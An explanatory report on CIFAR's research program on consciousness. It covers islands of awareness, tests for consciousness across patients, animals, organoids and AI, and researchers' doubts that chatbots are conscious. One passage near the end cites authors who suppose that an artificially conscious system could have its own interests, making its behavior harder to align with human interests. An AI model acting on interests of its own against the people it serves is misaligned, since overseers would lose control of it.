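Owen and Goodale originally asked about the "biological basis for human consciousness that sets us apart from other species". This phrase could mean that only humans are conscious, or that human consciousness differs from that of other animals. They asked partly because they thought the answer would help explain many neurological diseases.

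Brain Canada's list of themes omits the contrast with other species and includes disorders of consciousness as a separate theme. In one study from this period, Anil Seth, Marcello Massimini of the University of Milan and their colleagues examined how brain activity changes as sleepers become more or less conscious. According to Brain Canada, they found that the complexity of the activity rises and falls with the level of consciousness. Roughly, activity is complex if no simple repeating pattern describes it. A measure like this is attractive because it doesn't require the subject to answer questions.

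In 2020 CIFAR said that the program would "move away from broad exploratory themes", but the new areas of emphasis that Farrow listed were still broad: education, aesthetics, art, emerging technology and policy, with a particular focus on AI and virtual reality. The core questions were still about human consciousness, and CIFAR did not suggest that an AI system might be conscious.

Some of this was already under way. CIFAR published articles on virtual reality and consciousness in June and August 2019, before the first review. It published another in July 2020 on neuroscience and extended reality, a term that covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. The program brought its fellows together with people from the industry. They discussed what makes an experience immersive and how researchers could use the technology to study the brain and body.

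In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) give examples of how researchers can use it. They can give someone a virtual body or limb to study the feeling of owning a body, or keep a real object in front of a person from reaching awareness. But CIFAR's page names no experiment or product that came out of the meetings, so it is hard to tell what either side gained. Neither education nor art is among the program's highlights on that page or in the 2026 statement of aims.

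### Islands of awareness

A better-documented project began at a program meeting in December 2018. Massimini gave a short talk about a patient who is conscious after a coma but cannot interact with anyone. Seth had been thinking about hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect part of the brain but leave it alive in the skull. Tim Bayne, who had flown in from Australia and couldn't sleep, wrote about the philosophical questions until 5 a.m. and sent the other two an outline by breakfast. Farrow (2020) tells this story in *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness*, an interview with the three of them.

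In their January 2020 paper, they asked whether brain tissue with no input from the world and no way of acting on it could be an "island of awareness". Besides disconnected hemispheres, they considered organoids and brains kept alive outside the body.

Massimini thinks such islands must exist, at least in patients with brain injuries. Nobody would deny that someone who has lost all sensation and can communicate only by blinking one eye is conscious. If a surgeon then cut the last nerve fiber to the eyelid, there would be no reason for the person's experience to vanish. This argument is strong for a whole adult brain with a lifetime of experience, much weaker for half a brain, and weaker still for an organoid that has never had any input.

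The three researchers later helped test the hemisphere case. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* describes an October 2025 study that used EEG to record brain activity in ten children before and after a hemispherotomy, on average 20 months apart. Slow waves, which are typical of deep sleep, dominated the disconnected hemispheres. Seth interprets this to mean that consciousness in those hemispheres is absent or diminished.

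Massimini warned that slow waves are not conclusive, because they can also occur in conscious people, for example during psychedelic trips. Another group scanned the brains of 26 people who had had the operation and found the usual brain networks largely intact on the disconnected side. That doesn't show that this side is conscious, since the same networks persist under anesthesia. The evidence so far is against an island of awareness in these patients, though Bayne told Scientific American that the idea still tempts him in principle.

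The 2020 paper had proposed using measures of complexity to look for islands of awareness. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from researchers at the University of Liège, questioned this. As its title suggests, a high score might show only that the tissue's activity is complex. Researchers can check the measure against what people report when they wake up, but they cannot question a disconnected hemisphere.

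### A test that works on adults may fail elsewhere

Thirteen members of the program took up this general problem in a paper published in May 2024. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, discuss seven proposed tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command following | Ask a person to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home | Brain activity like that of healthy people |
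| Narrative comprehension | Play part of a film or its soundtrack | Brain activity like that of healthy people following the story |
| Sniff | Present pleasant and unpleasant smells | A smaller sniff than for plain air |
| Perturbational complexity index | Stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its response with EEG | A response as complex as in responsive people |
| Global effect | Repeat a pattern of sounds, then break it | A brain response to the break in the overall pattern |
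| Unlimited associative learning | Teach new combinations of stimuli, then change what they signal | Flexible, reversible learning |
| AI consciousness test | Examine an isolated AI system | Apparently spontaneous use of ideas about inner experience |

Several came from people in the program. Owen's laboratory developed the first two, and Eva Jablonka, a program advisor, worked on the learning test.

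This paper is almost certainly the "global study" that program members "launched", according to CIFAR's 2024–25 impact report. The phrase is misleading because the paper reviews existing work and contains no new experiments, and its authors, though they work in several countries, all belonged to the program.

A test's sensitivity and specificity determine how informative its results are. Sensitivity is the proportion of conscious subjects who pass, specificity is the proportion of unconscious subjects who fail, and both depend on who takes the test.

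Command following, for example, has limited sensitivity as a test of consciousness, because a conscious patient might fail it through deafness or trouble understanding speech. Its specificity in humans is probably high, because an unconscious person is unlikely to imagine tennis on request. In an invented example, half of conscious patients pass and only 1 percent of unconscious ones do. If one in five patients is conscious, a pass raises the probability that a particular patient is conscious from 20 percent to about 93 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 11 percent.

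A chatbot can also take the test through written commands, but chatbots routinely follow commands and would presumably do so whether or not they were conscious. If unconscious chatbots pass as often as conscious ones would, a pass is no evidence of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) builds on this point by working out a separate likelihood ratio for each population, meaning how much more probable a result is if the system is conscious than if it isn't.

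Tests for consciousness are also hard to use on other populations. Infants and animals can't understand the instructions, an organoid can't sniff or watch a film, and a conventional AI system has no brain to stimulate with a magnetic pulse. The test designed for AI looks for spontaneous use of ideas about inner experience, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of such ideas, so it is hard to call their use of them spontaneous.

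Tests are also harder to evaluate in these populations. If an unresponsive patient passes a test and later recovers, the recovery is some evidence that the test was right. There is no obvious equivalent for an octopus or an AI system.

### How the program's members would validate a test

Bayne and colleagues propose describing every test by its target population, sensitivity, specificity, and the degree of confidence the evidence supports in those two estimates. They then compare three ways of justifying that confidence.

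The simplest way to justify a new test is to argue that it is a version of one that people already accept. Doctors treat a patient's visible response to a command as evidence of consciousness, so they have reason to accept a response that shows up only in a brain scan. This argument works for patients, but it cannot justify using the new test on a population where the original test doesn't work.

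Another approach is to derive a test from a theory of consciousness. Supporters of the global effect test, for example, appeal to global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory and speech. But researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and most were written with adult humans in mind. The approach may also be circular, because confirming a theory seems to require already knowing which systems are conscious.

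Experiments have done little to narrow the range of theories of consciousness. Mudrik and collaborators built a database of studies of these theories, which the program's page lists as a highlight. Cleeremans and colleagues report that only 15 percent of the experiments challenged a theory and 7 percent were designed to test more than one. This has serious consequences for AI because, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out, different theories can imply conflicting conclusions about the same system, and the choice between them is arbitrary without an argument for one theory.

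The authors prefer a third approach, which they call the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying nature. The strategy assumes that consciousness is one, and it proceeds in steps:

1. Give several tests to healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and see which tests agree.
2. Apply those tests to a neighboring population, such as unresponsive patients, along with new tests that suit it.
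3. Use the pattern of agreement to revise confidence in each test, including for healthy adults, and then move on to a more distant population.

Their model is the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, then built instruments that mostly agreed with those judgments, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct judgments made by touch.

In the paper's illustration, researchers give five tests to three neighboring populations. Two of the tests agree in all three populations, while the fifth agrees with none of the others and so should lose credibility. Individual cases can be harder. If a patient imagines playing tennis on command but shows no sign of following a film, either test could be wrong. The paper proposes weighing the two by their known error rates, but acknowledges that good starting estimates are hard to get.

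### Critics and replies

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy but would include a wide range of animals in the first phase. Researchers can give many tests to many species at different ages, which makes it easier to see which results cluster together.

They also object that the 2024 paper leaves out nearly all the tests that animal researchers use, such as tests of planning, metacognition and dream-like sleep. The one exception is unlimited associative learning, which they consider a theory about a package of abilities. They also question the paper's chart of where each test might apply. The chart rates the complexity index as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds, and command following as more promising for AI than for monkeys.

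In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply that they never meant to leave animals until last. They had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients, and placed organoids and AI further away. They add that the chart was meant to show where tests apply, not to rank populations.

That last defense is hard to reconcile with the original paper. According to its caption, the chart divides the populations into levels by a "provisional order of validation", and the paper's summary recommends starting with difficult human cases and then moving to animals, AI and organoids. But the critics overstate their case when they say the chart implies studying AI before animals, because it lists animals first.

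The reply is more convincing on the need to start with humans. Researchers link certain eye movements in sleep to dreaming only because people wake up and describe their dreams, so a test of dream-like sleep in octopuses relies on human reports. That justifies studying healthy adults first, but it doesn't show whether coma patients should come before monkeys.

Bayne and colleagues consider a different objection the most pressing. Consciousness might have one physical basis in humans and a quite different one elsewhere, in which case a strategy that starts from humans could miss the other kind. They answer that any inquiry has to start with the clear cases, that nobody has yet found evidence of a second kind of consciousness, and that complexity measures have already worked well across sleep, anesthesia and coma. The second answer is weak, because if researchers are testing for human-like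 consciousness, they could easily miss another kind. Complexity measures have worked well, but all of that evidence comes from humans.

### Where AI fits

The 2024–25 impact report goes furthest on AI. CIFAR lists machines among the things in which the program's members want to detect consciousness, and says, without explaining how, that the research could "reshape AI oversight".

The 2026 renewal announcement is more restrained about AI. It names AI, alongside neuroscience, philosophy and developmental psychology, as a perspective that the program brings to the subject, but the things it studies are humans, nonhuman animals and "synthetic biological systems". CIFAR doesn't define that last phrase. It would naturally cover xenobots, which are artificial organisms that scientists build from animal cells, and organoids, but not a language model running on computer chips. The announcement also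 mentions "computational markers" of consciousness, which could be features to look for in an AI system or simply quantities that a computer calculates from brain recordings.

CIFAR describes the program differently again on its web page, where it lists AI as a branch of computer science that contributes to the program. The page still includes the sentence "The quality of our consciousness is what sets us apart from other species", which closely echoes the 2014 question and is probably left over from it. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with studying animals, since CIFAR is claiming only that human consciousness is different.

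Members have been much more explicit in their own writing. Cleeremans is a fellow of the program, and Mudrik and Seth were already co-directors when the three published their article in October 2025. They see no reason to think that OpenAI's GPT-5 experiences anything during a conversation. AI systems may resemble humans in ways that don't matter for consciousness, such as fluent language, and lack things that do, such as a living body. They leave open whether the right computation would be enough for consciousness or whether a system would also have to be alive.

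Cleeremans and colleagues advise against trying to create artificial consciousness. Developers could copy a conscious system in huge numbers, and it might suffer in ways that people would not recognize. It might also have its own interests, which would make its behavior harder to align with human interests. Seth had made a similar argument about organoids in 2020, telling Farrow that even a tiny chance of creating "farms" of suffering tissue deserved attention in advance.

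They think a more immediate danger is that people will wrongly believe AI systems are conscious. People who believe this may be easier to manipulate, and may give machines moral concern that humans and animals need more. But learning to ignore the impression that a system is conscious could make people more callous, because they would be treating something that seems conscious as a mere object.

These views are not CIFAR policy. According to the publisher's note, the article's claims are the authors' alone and do not necessarily represent their organizations. The authors' doubts about AI would be consistent with a decision to study organoids and exclude chatbots in the program's new term, but CIFAR has not said that it made such a decision.
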